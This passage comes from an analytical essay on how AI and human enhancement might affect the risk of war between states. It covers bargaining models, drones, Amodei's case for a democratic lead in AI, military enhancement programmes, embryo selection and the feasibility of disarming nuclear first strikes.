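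In 2023 the think tank ran two crisis games with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players had to protect an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other was told they were unknown. In the first round, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves, though the group without an estimate put more effort into talking to the rival. With so few players, the games could have missed a fairly large effect. They also tested how people act when they know about a rival's AI, not whether AI forecasts bring two governments closer to agreement.

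Forecasts can prevent a war only if both governments reach similar estimates. Suppose A and B both think A has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but its true chance is 75 per cent. Both would prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 per cent to war. If A alone then gets an accurate forecast, it will demand at least 65 per cent, and B will still concede no more than 60. A could show B the forecast, but B would suspect A of having designed the model to produce a convenient answer. To prove otherwise, A might have to reveal its war plans, which was Japan's difficulty in 1904.

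Governments also have reasons to make themselves hard to forecast. In a 2008 model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, states that begin with no secrets about their strength choose to create some, for instance by arming unpredictably. Two great powers with similar technology might therefore end up about as uncertain as before. A great power would probably learn more about a much weaker state, which has fewer ways to hide its forces or vary its plans.

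Better forecasts would help a great power's generals as well as its diplomats. An army that can predict where its enemy will be loses fewer soldiers, so AI may reduce the losses from war at the same time as it reduces disagreement about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 55 per cent and B puts its own at 60. Together they are 15 points too optimistic. If fighting would also lose each side the equivalent of 10 points, they can still make a deal, because their combined losses of 20 are greater than their excess optimism. If AI cuts the excess to 10 points but also cuts each side's losses to 4, no deal is left that both would prefer to war, because their combined losses are now only 8.

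Nor do forecasts remove the motive for preventive war, which better information can even strengthen.

### Stronger defenders and contented states

If AI made attacks harder, it could reduce the risk of war without the two sides agreeing on anything. Sensors and software that detect an army gathering would make surprise attacks harder, and cheap drones might let a small country sink much of an invasion fleet. An attacker might use AI to predict the defender's moves, but it would need a lot of data that the defender tries to protect, and the defender could make prediction harder by choosing at random between several plans. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defence once several states had it.

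However, published information probably makes AI look more defensive than it is, because governments advertise their defensive systems to discourage attackers and keep their offensive ones secret. The sensors that find an invasion fleet might also help find a rival's missile submarines. But a government could not easily test whether it had found them all, and its rival could respond by building more weapons.

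A second version of the argument is that AI will mainly strengthen states that are content with existing borders, even if some of their new weapons are good for attacking. Strengthening these states is a less reliable source of peace than giving the defence an advantage. Suppose two states each hold half of something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. If AI favours the defence and cuts any attacker's chance of winning to 35 per cent, attacking is worth 25 on average to either state, so both prefer to keep the 50 they have.

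Suppose instead that AI gives the contented state a 65 per cent chance of winning, whoever attacks. Its rival is deterred just as firmly, since war is again worth only 25 to it. But war is worth 55 to the contented state, which is more than the 50 it already holds. Peace then depends on that state's current and later governments wanting no more than it has.

States also disagree about who is defending the existing order. The United States says it supports Taiwan to prevent a change by force, while China regards American arms sales to the island as help for a breakaway province. If AI made Taiwan easier to defend, an invasion would probably become less likely, but Beijing would not see the change as neutral.

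### Machines in place of soldiers

When a drone is shot down, no crew members die and there are no prisoners for the public to demand back, so leaders can more easily choose not to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets and then called off the attack, saying that the estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In some war games, players have also responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

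This restraint depends on what the machine was doing as well as on whether anyone was inside. Early-warning satellites have no crew, but destroying one could look like the start of a nuclear attack. An uncrewed drone can still kill people if it crashes into a block of flats.

Having less to lose also tempts governments to take more risks. A government may send drones where it would not send pilots, and its rival may be quicker to shoot at them. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of leading to retaliation and the loss of a drone has a 2 per cent chance. If governments lose 600 drones where they would have lost 100 crewed aircraft, they will retaliate about 12 times instead of 10. These figures are invented, and it is unclear how much more often governments would lose drones, but the example shows that calmer reactions to each incident do not guarantee less retaliation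 overall.

Replacing soldiers with robots could also remove a domestic restraint on the attacker. Soldiers and their families suffer from a war and can object to it, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. His warning about too few "fingers on the button" applies to a ruler who wants to invade a neighbour as well as to one who wants to crush opponents at home.

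### Growth and the value of conquest

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to greatly speed up economic growth and create "a world of abundance" if its developers are careful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also lists global peace among the areas in which AI could bring enormous advances. An old argument links prosperity to peace. Norman Angell claimed in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer made modern countries richer, because their wealth came from trade and credit that an invasion would disrupt. AI might strengthen this argument. A government that can enlarge its economy every year by building data centres and laboratories has little need for a neighbour's farmland, and a war would put its own growth at risk.

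In the example from Fearon's model, suppose both economies grow fivefold and the damage a war would do to each state grows with them, from 10 to 50, while the disputed land is still worth 100. War is then worth nothing to either state (half of 100, minus 50), and both would accept almost any settlement.

The land's value could also rise fivefold, to 500, if it contains chip factories, minerals or cheap electricity for data centres. Each side's cost of war would then be 10 per cent of the land's value, as it was before the growth. AI could also make some conquests more profitable. Skilled workers can flee an invader or refuse to work for it, but a captured data centre might keep running unless its owners had erased the models or could disable the chips remotely.

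Growth would also have to reach both sides at a similar pace. If one economy grew much faster, its rival would face the shift in power that makes preventive war tempting, even if the rival was getting richer too. Countries also fight for reasons other than wealth. The First World War began four years after Angell's book appeared, although he had argued that such a war would be futile and had not claimed that it was impossible.

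### A lead for the democracies

Amodei has also argued that democracies need to stay ahead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, and eventually even its adversaries would do better to accept the same offer than to compete with a stronger opponent. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) likewise urged the incoming Trump administration to establish a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world.

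In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of AI, but opposed American companies slowing down by more than their lead over Chinese projects. He warned that China could otherwise dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He said that restrictions on China could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Sputnik, *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

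A lead in AI could deter aggression by making the aggressor more likely to lose. If it raises the democracies' chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, the value of war to their rival falls from 40 to 20. Deterrence works best once the lead exists and has stopped growing. In Fearon's model of shifting power, a state never gains by attacking a rival that already has a 70 per cent chance of winning and will not get any stronger. The danger of an attack comes earlier, when the rival is about to become much stronger. China would face such a rival, or might at least appear to, if the democracies planned to widen their lead over three to five years, though nuclear weapons could make an attack far too damaging to China to be worthwhile.

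In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, makes this objection without the model. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

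Bauschard's other main objection is that Amodei does not explain how a lead in AI becomes military domination. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or engineers, and a new release can put the other country's model ahead within a month. Bauschard says domination depends on a specific gap in capability, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the other side cannot detect or recover from. Governments would need to know whether the gap was large enough to defeat countermeasures and how long it would last.

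The current lead is short by this standard. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, but argues that armed forces take years to absorb new AI. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence. A lead this small probably deters very little, though it should not frighten Beijing much either. A lead large enough to deter an attack may also provoke one while it is being built.

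Another critic, Vagle (2026), argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that Americans underestimate their lead, and that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in long-range missiles. If Vagle is right, the United States can safely slow down more than Amodei's critics in Washington think, and has less reason to alarm China by trying to extend its lead.

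Chinese officials and state media have not treated the proposed lead as reassuring. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Amodei of fearmongering, and that a Global Times editorial called his essay a "Cold War playbook". In the article Sputnik carried, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang said it was contradictory to ask China to cooperate while trying to slow its progress. Others accused Amodei of protecting his company's business. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but that does not make his argument wrong. State media also have their own reasons to object to export controls, so these reactions are limited evidence of what Chinese leaders fear.

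Those leaders might have more reason to worry about how the lead would be used. The Decoder reports that in his January 2026 essay Amodei also wanted democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A government that expected this would see the American lead as a threat to its survival, even without an invasion. Deterrence works by threatening a state with harm if it attacks, so it fails if the state expects to be undermined whether or not it attacks.

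A lead in AI also does not deter the country that has it from starting a war. The magazine Current Affairs criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects that the US government he wants to strengthen had just invaded a sovereign country. Other countries would have reason to doubt American promises of restraint, because Burdette and Demelash's work supports the suspicion that a state might fight to keep a monopoly on AGI.

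The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole strategy. He argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China, because a country that wins a race to AGI before anyone knows how to control it does not have a weapon it can use. Bauschard sees the same problem in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that governments will still be able to command it.

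## Opposed views on human enhancement and war

The hopes and fears described so far are mostly about machines, but governments also pay for research into enhancing the people who use them. Some writers expect this research to start an arms race in drugs, implants and genes, or even a war between altered and unaltered humans. Others think the enhancements are too small and too slow to frighten a rival into fighting. Both sides often argue about technologies that nobody has built, so this section begins with those that exist.

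### What the technologies can do

*Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, distinguishes optimisation, which brings people up to the limits of human biology, from enhancement, which takes them beyond those limits. A drug that helps an exhausted pilot perform like a rested one is closer to optimisation, as are most of the improvements armed forces have achieved so far.

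Stimulants are the only form of enhancement that armed forces have used on a large scale. *Transhumanism and War* (Al-Rodhan, 2015) dates American troops' wide use of amphetamine to the 1960s, and their first use of modafinil, which the military hoped would be safer, to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The British defence ministry bought an estimated 24,000 modafinil tablets in 2004. Both drugs help tired people stay alert, but they only postpone the need for sleep, and amphetamine can be addictive. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, once set out to keep soldiers thinking clearly for at least 96 hours without sleep (McIntosh, 2010, *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*), but no known drug does this safely.

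An exoskeleton is a wearable frame that supports some of the weight a soldier carries. Passive versions redistribute the load, and powered ones add force with motors. Small Wars Journal's *Forging the Future Soldier* (2026) describes programmes in the United States, China and Russia. The American military began work on an armoured "Iron Man" suit in 2013 and gave up in 2019 because it could not solve the problem of power supply or make the parts work together. The US Army now hopes to have a working suit by 2040, starting with a frame for the legs. China has tested powered suits for carrying supplies at high altitude, and Russia has reportedly tried exoskeletons with mine-clearing teams in Syria. Batteries are still heavy and run down quickly, and a soldier whose battery dies may be worse off than one who trained to carry the load unaided.

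Brain stimulation passes a weak electric current or magnetic pulses through the skull. In tests that the US Air Force's research laboratory made public in 2014, stimulation kept soldiers alert for as long as 30 hours and worked much better than caffeine. Al-Rodhan calls this work experimental but also writes that the American military was already using stimulation to improve drone pilots' performance. Good laboratory results do not show that stimulation would help a crew under fire, and scientists have warned of unintended effects.

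Brain-computer interfaces have so far mainly helped paralysed patients, who have used implants to move cursors and type. In two experiments published in 2023, implants turned attempted speech into text at roughly 60 to 80 words a minute. This is about half the speed of normal conversation, so a healthy soldier can still give an order faster by talking. Private investors, the US National Institutes of Health and DARPA fund this research, and companies such as Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics are developing implants. DARPA has also funded work on interfaces that need no surgery, which healthy soldiers would accept more readily.

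Gene editing can change the DNA of body cells, which affects only the patient, or of embryos, which passes the change on to later generations. Doctors now use it to treat a few inherited diseases. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, which he had tried to make resistant to HIV. Nobody has shown that gene editing can make a healthy adult stronger or cleverer.

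Military spending on enhancement appears modest. All biotechnology together received less than 4 per cent of DARPA's funding in 2024, according to Davis and colleagues.

### The evidence for Chinese "super soldiers"

American officials and analysts often warn that China is trying to create biologically enhanced soldiers. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that China had run tests on members of its armed forces for this purpose. He published no evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether he meant gene editing or an ordinary drug trial.

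Davis and colleagues write that Chinese military institutes are "reportedly" pursuing gene editing and brain-computer interfaces for soldiers. They think looser ethical standards could make China the leader in biological enhancement by 2030, and they cite He Jiankui's experiment as an example of those standards. The experiment is evidence of weak oversight in 2018 but not of a military programme. He Jiankui was trying to prevent a disease, and the Chinese government condemned him and a court later sent him to prison.

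Some claims look weaker when traced to their sources. Favaro and Schwarz (2022), in *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, write that China published a report showing its readiness to augment its troops, but their endnote cites a 2019 article by two American analysts. An article in Small Wars Journal mentions a Chinese military experiment that put a gene from the tardigrade, a tiny, very hardy animal, into human embryonic stem cells to help them resist radiation. Making cells in a dish resist radiation is still far from making a soldier resist it. The article also quotes Chinese military leaders on "specific ethnic genetic attacks", which would be biological weapons rather than enhancements.

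There is better evidence that the Chinese armed forces are interested in human enhancement, since Chinese policy encourages them to adopt civilian research. But American documents could look just as alarming in Beijing. Michael Goldblatt, who ran DARPA's biology research until 2003, told scientists that soldiers "having no physical, physiological, or cognitive limitations" would be the key to dominance. A 2019 Pentagon study was titled *Cyborg Soldier 2050*. DARPA also had projects to help people digest grass and climb walls like lizards. A Chinese analyst could cite all this as evidence that America was building super soldiers, although none have appeared.

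Neither China nor the United States can easily disprove the other's suspicions, because outsiders cannot see what an army does to its soldiers in a laboratory. Davis and colleagues expect that widespread reports of enhanced Chinese units could be enough to pressure the United States to catch up.

### Fear of falling behind

McIntosh, a political scientist, argues that governments' uncertainty about what their rivals are doing creates a security dilemma, because each has reason to act as if the worst were true. Companies' profits and people's wish to feel better also encourage enhancement. He thinks regulation is virtually certain to fail, partly because nobody could verify or enforce a worldwide ban. Countries might also enhance different traits, according to their values, and so grow further apart.

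Events since 2010 give McIntosh mixed support. He cited experts who thought legal obstacles would delay human experiments with heritable changes until about 2019, but warned that scientists might ignore the rules, as He Jiankui did in 2018. But no race followed, and no government has announced a programme to copy the experiment for military use.

Jervis's reasoning about arms races also supports both views. Modafinil keeps an invader awake as well as a sentry, so nobody can tell whether it is meant for attack or defense, and that makes the security dilemma worse. But a government can match a rival's drug with a similar one, which costs little and gives the rival no reason to buy more. A race would continue only if each new enhancement required a larger one in response, and the human body limits how far that could go.

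Al-Rodhan thinks many countries may join a race, but he also worries about how enhanced soldiers would fight. If drugs or implants dulled emotions such as fear and remorse, war could become more brutal and former enemies would find it harder to make peace. He expects a country with enhanced troops to consider them legitimate while others consider them unfair, as happened with American drone strikes. McIntosh suggests that armies might even try to suppress the natural human reluctance to kill.

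Most of this concerns how soldiers behave once a war has begun. The prospect of greater brutality might deter a government from starting a war in which its own people would suffer. The danger to peace would come after the war, when people with more to avenge may be more willing to fight again. No known drug or implant reliably removes remorse, so Al-Rodhan's fear is about possible future armies.

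Davis and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about American enhancements. Troops who needed less sleep and fewer supplies would be easier to deploy, which would make a threat to send them more credible. But, like drones, these troops would also make it cheaper to start a war, which leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

### A model of the race

Klerx (2025), in *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement*, turns the idea of a race into a game between two major powers, A and B. In each period, each power divides a budget of 1 between AI and enhancement, and its spending adds to its capability in each. A power gains α if its lead in AI exceeds a certain threshold, and β if its lead in enhancement exceeds another. It also bears the costs and risks of its programmes, *C*. In the simplest version, with only one period, A's payoff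 is:

*U* = α·1[*I* − *I*′ > Δ₁] + β·1[*H* − *H*′ > Δ₂] − *C*

Here *I* and *H* are A's levels of AI and enhancement, *I*′ and *H*′ are B's, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two thresholds. The expression 1[…] equals one if the condition in brackets is true and zero otherwise. B's payoff has the same form.

Klerx looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. He does not derive one, but he suggests that each power might choose between the two technologies partly at random if neither is clearly more valuable, or that both might concentrate on the more valuable one. He also expects a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides spend too much because each fears the other's advantage.

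A small example illustrates this. Suppose each power either puts its whole budget into one technology, at a cost of 2, or spends nothing. A lead in AI is worth 10, a lead in enhancement is worth 4, and a power leads only if it alone has invested in that technology. If A chooses AI and B chooses enhancement, A gets 8 and B gets 2. Neither would gain by changing its choice. B, for instance, would get −2 by switching to AI, where it could only match A, and 0 by spending nothing.

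With the payoffs in Klerx's formula, the two powers can settle into different specialities and both do better than if neither had invested. There is no prisoner's dilemma, because a power loses nothing when its rival gets ahead. The payoffs therefore leave out the fear of the rival that is supposed to drive the race.

The result changes if falling behind hurts a power as much as leading helps it. When A chooses AI, B gets −8 from enhancement (4 − 10 − 2), −10 from spending nothing and −2 from also choosing AI. AI is the best choice whatever the rival does, so both powers invest in it, neither leads, and each loses 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma of the kind Klerx describes, but neither power spends anything on enhancement.

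Powers that could divide their budgets more finely might still buy some human enhancement, especially if the first investments brought the largest gains. Klerx thinks it realistic to assume exponentially increasing returns in both AI and human enhancement. That is hard to believe for enhancement, since no drug can give a soldier more than 24 waking hours a day.

The model also does not include an option for either power to attack, so it cannot show whether the wasteful competition it describes would end in war. Klerx writes that unequal enhancement is already increasing militarisation, but he gives no example.

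### Seconds in a nuclear crisis

Favaro and Schwarz, writing for the Arms Control Association, examine how brain-computer interfaces could affect nuclear decisions, which are already fast. Once an American president orders a launch, land-based missiles can be launched within about five minutes and submarine missiles within 15.

Favaro and Schwarz imagine three uses of a brain-computer interface. It might send data and an AI system's recommendations directly to a president's military advisers, who could then respond faster but might accept a bad recommendation without discussing it. It might link the launch crews, so that they received orders sooner but had less time to notice an error. Or it might send a missile warning into the brain of an officer like Stanislav Petrov. Favaro and Schwarz ask whether he could then have told the machine's judgement from his own.

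The third use would create a danger that a faster computer screen would not, because an officer would find it much harder to doubt something that felt like their own thought than something they read on a screen. This use is also the most speculative of the three, because no existing implant can put a judgement into someone's mind.

Whether saving time is dangerous depends on how the time is used. If enemy missiles are 20 minutes away and the launch procedure takes five, leaders have at most 15 minutes to decide. Cutting the procedure to three minutes would give them up to 17. Using the extra two minutes to check the warning would reduce the risk of error, but the risk would rise if faster equipment led everyone to act sooner.

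Simpler devices could make nuclear forces safer. Missile crews on prolonged alert have reported visual hallucinations, poor balance and slowed movements. Commanders could use wearable sensors to see when a crew needed a break. Favaro and Schwarz also caution against hype and say widespread augmentation is still some distance away.

Militaries already use stimulants, which may contribute to mistakes. In April 2002 an American pilot over Afghanistan mistook a Canadian training exercise for hostile fire and dropped a bomb that killed four soldiers. His lawyers blamed the amphetamines that the Air Force had issued, while military investigators blamed a lack of flight discipline. The case does not prove that the drug caused the mistake, and without it the pilot might have been tired, which is also dangerous.

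### Altered and unaltered populations

Heritable genetic changes could eventually affect everyone in a society, whereas enhancing soldiers changes only one part of it, usually for a limited time. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed a treaty to ban human cloning and heritable genetic modification because they feared that these techniques would create a new human species or subspecies. The altered humans might see unaltered humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and unaltered humans who expected this might try to kill the altered humans first. The paper therefore calls such experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

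A genetically enhanced group cannot guarantee that it will respect other people's rights once it is much stronger than they are. This commitment problem could lead to war between states if one country encouraged genetic enhancement while another banned it. If both groups lived in the same country, oppression or civil war would be more likely.

Ronald Bailey, whom McIntosh quotes, replies that political equality has never depended on equal abilities. Liberal societies already apply the same laws to brilliant and stupid people, and he sees no reason they should not treat enhanced and unenhanced people the same way. McIntosh accepts that this might work inside a liberal society but points out that the world as a whole is not one.

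Wide access to enhancement could also keep altered and unaltered people from diverging. Annas and colleagues dismiss this as "pie in the sky" because fewer than 10 per cent of people had access to modern medicine. But unequal access to medicine has not by itself led to genocide. Their argument also depends on altered people no longer regarding the others as fellow humans.

In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda writes that radical genetic enhancement could speed up the emergence of a new species, but places this change in the very distant future. In *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*, Kornienko (2025) also challenges the fear that genetic enhancement endangers humanity's existence.

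The treaty that Annas and colleagues propose would require governments to ban starting a pregnancy with a modified or cloned embryo. They leave the details of monitoring and enforcement for later. Gregory Stock, a supporter of genetic enhancement whom they cite, thinks such a treaty would be unenforceable because every country would have an economic reason to break it.

### Embryo selection and national strength

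Embryo selection is closer to practical use because it does not require gene editing. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic can test them and implant the one with the best genetic prediction for some trait. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examines the use of this method to raise intelligence. They describe human ability in the abstract as a key determinant of "national outcomes" and a major contributor to science. The abstract appears in *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by MIRI, a research institute where Shulman had worked. A government that agreed with them might want to adopt embryo selection before its rivals did.

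On average, the best of ten embryos scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for that couple's embryos. Shulman and Bostrom used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern used genetic data from 2016 and 2017 and put the upper limit at 9 points. Less accurate predictions would give a smaller gain.

If a country achieved the full 9-point gain in one birth out of ten, starting in 2027, the average IQ of children born each year would rise by 0.9 points. By 2057 the oldest of these children would be 30, and the average for everyone aged 20 to 65 would have risen by only about 0.2 points. The effect on exceptional ability would be larger. If IQ scores kept their usual bell-shaped distribution, the number of children born each year who would score above 145 would rise by about 50 per cent. That might help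 the country's science, but its rivals would have decades to notice and do the same.

Shulman and Bostrom also expected gradual change. A summary from Radio Bostrom, which offers audio versions of Bostrom's papers, says embryo selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. Larger effects could build up over several generations, or sooner if scientists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. They could then select an embryo, use its cells to make new eggs or sperm, and repeat the process several times without waiting for each generation to grow up.

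EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies the production of those eggs and sperm as the main technical obstacle. Public opinion is also an obstacle. In the surveys the article cites, 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Support for IVF was also low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but rose sharply afterwards.

Even if the technique worked, the first children would need about 20 years to become scientists or soldiers. Power would shift so slowly that a government would have little reason to attack a rival, and would do better to start its own programme.

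### A war over superior machines

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, forecast a war over whether humans should create their own successors. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that people would divide this century over "artilects", artificial intellects vastly superior to humans. "Cosmists" would want to build them, while "Terrans" would fear that the machines might exterminate humanity. He expected the Terrans to attack before the machines existed, because afterwards it would be too late, and he thought the war would kill billions of people.

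De Garis also thought that people who merged with machines would alarm the Terrans. In his view, a person with enough computing power added to the brain would be more machine than human, so enhancement would not offer a safe compromise between the two camps.

The Terrans reason the same way as a state considering a preventive attack. But both camps have supporters in many countries, and a war between states would require governments to take opposite sides. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both support advanced AI, and each worries more about the other's systems than about building advanced AI at all. De Garis estimated the death toll partly by extending the rising tolls of past wars, but that trend is weak evidence about whether this war would happen.

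### Better leaders and gentler soldiers

Enhancement could also improve the judgement of people who decide whether to fight. According to Adam Henschke's article for the International Committee of the Red Cross, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that humanity urgently needs to make better moral decisions and should use neurological technology to do so. *Developing the Super Soldier* (Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal, 2018) reports that the ethicist Jesse Kirkpatrick similarly asks whether enhancement could make soldiers more composed or sympathetic instead of deadlier. A calmer officer might be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

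Doctors cannot yet adjust the brain so precisely. Henschke cites the electrodes that surgeons implant deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease. Depending on the study, between 1.5 and 25 per cent of subjects showed depression, and in one study 2 per cent became more aggressive. A patient might accept those risks for relief from a serious illness, but in an officer who controls weapons, greater aggression would defeat the purpose of the treatment.

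McIntosh objects that gentler people would be at the mercy of those who refused to change: "In a world of sheep, the wolves rule." The example of two states that dispute something worth 100 partly supports this objection. Suppose A's leaders come to see war as twice as costly, at 20 instead of 10. They will now accept a settlement of 30, when before they would have insisted on 40. War becomes easier to avoid, but B can press A into a worse deal. Any government that foresaw this would hesitate to make its own leaders gentler first.

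Better judgement would be easier to accept, because a leader who reads evidence more accurately serves both the country and peace. It would not remove every cause of war, since two clear-headed leaders can still face a commitment problem. Some improvements may not need new technology. In the volume by Braun and colleagues, the psychologist James Picano concludes that soldiers' resilience is easily depleted and depends on sleep, exercise, rest and good leadership.

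### Soldiers beside machines

AI could make much of this competition unimportant. An exoskeleton helps a soldier carry ammunition, but a small robotic vehicle can also carry it and does not get tired. A stimulant keeps a sentry awake for a few more hours, but software can monitor a camera feed all week. Ryan Anderson, also in the volume by Braun and colleagues, thinks current policy already overstates how much physical and cognitive enhancement helps armies succeed. If machines continue to improve much faster than people, governments will have less reason to fear a rival's enhanced soldiers.

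Enhancement would become more valuable if armed forces still needed people but those people could not keep up with their machines. If a commander must approve every drone strike and needs 30 seconds to assess each target, the force can attack at most 120 targets an hour, however many drones it has. An interface that cut the time to 20 seconds without making the assessment worse would raise the limit to 180. Supporters of augmentation argue for combining people and machines on these grounds, and Davis and colleagues imagine a soldier directing a whole swarm through a brain-computer interface.

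A government that wants more speed could instead let the drones choose their own targets, which would bring back the danger of machines reacting to machines. Enhancement might therefore help keep people in control, provided they had time to think and did not just approve strikes faster. Jean Vettel and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory propose a gentler method that does not require an implant. They would measure signals from a soldier's brain and use them to adapt a machine's help to the soldier's needs.

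Connecting soldiers to machines would also give an enemy something new to attack. Davis and colleagues mention weapons that could disable exoskeletons or jam brain-computer interfaces. An army that depended on such devices might lose much of its strength in the first minutes of a war, which would increase the reward for striking first.

AI may also speed up the development of enhancements, for example by helping researchers find new drugs, as Klerx notes. That would weaken the argument that enhancement changes military power too slowly to cause a war. But drug trials would still take years, and children would not grow up any faster.

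## Would a lead in AI be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival?

Most warnings of a preventive war over AI assume that the leading state could overpower any rival. The hardest rival to overpower would be one that could still destroy the leader's cities after a first strike. Fearon doubts that AI could take away that ability, and the view that war over AI is unlikely depends heavily on his being right. Whether he is right depends largely on how many hidden weapons an attacker could find and destroy, how fast it could do so, and how sure of success it could be in advance.

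### What a disarming strike requires

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, they describe three ways an attacker could escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry launch orders. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back.

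A real attack would probably combine all three. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds two more conditions. The attacker must keep its rival from launching on warning, and its leaders must be willing to use nuclear weapons first, even if the fallout might kill tens of millions of people.

Suppose the rival has 100 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. One warhead survives on average. The chance that none survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. Other success rates give these results:

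| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Missile defence helps the attacker, but it also has to be very effective. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of the warheads and interceptors stop 80 per cent of the rest, each warhead still has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. That leaves the attacker no better off than in the second row of the table.

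In practice, many warheads would survive or be destroyed together. A single submarine can carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy. If the rival has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one survives. A single wrong assumption in the tracking software might also save every mobile launcher. The attacker could not rehearse on the real targets, so its leaders would have to trust an untested plan.

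### Silos have become easier to destroy

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming more vulnerable to counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Much of their evidence concerns missile accuracy, not AI. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of the article, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

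If each warhead has an independent 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker needs 49 warheads to have a 99 per cent chance of destroying it. If each warhead's chance is 90 per cent, the attacker needs two. For 200 silos, the total falls from 9,800 warheads to 400. An average of two silos would still survive, but aiming a third warhead at each silo would reduce that average to 0.2.

Lieber and Press also think that better sensors have made mobile missiles easier to find than in the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's. But they expect that the most powerful countries can still keep some forces safe, while weaker countries with small arsenals will find it hard to protect theirs. A lead in AI would therefore probably endanger North Korea's deterrent long before it endangered Russia's.

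### The contest between hiding and finding

Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks so that they can move, unlike missiles in silos. After half an hour, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cut the time between seeing the truck and hitting it to ten minutes, the area would shrink to about 310 square kilometres. But if the truck could drive twice as fast, that area would be four times as large.

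Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to this search, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. But a country can counter the search cheaply by hanging nets over its roads, moving its launchers at night or under cloud, and building decoys.

Suppose a nuclear-armed state hides 100 real launchers among 900 decoys, and an attacker's software classifies 95 per cent of each correctly. The software then identifies 95 of the launchers, wrongly labels 45 decoys as launchers, and misses five launchers. To be sure of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker would have to hit all 1,000 vehicles, and it might not have enough weapons.

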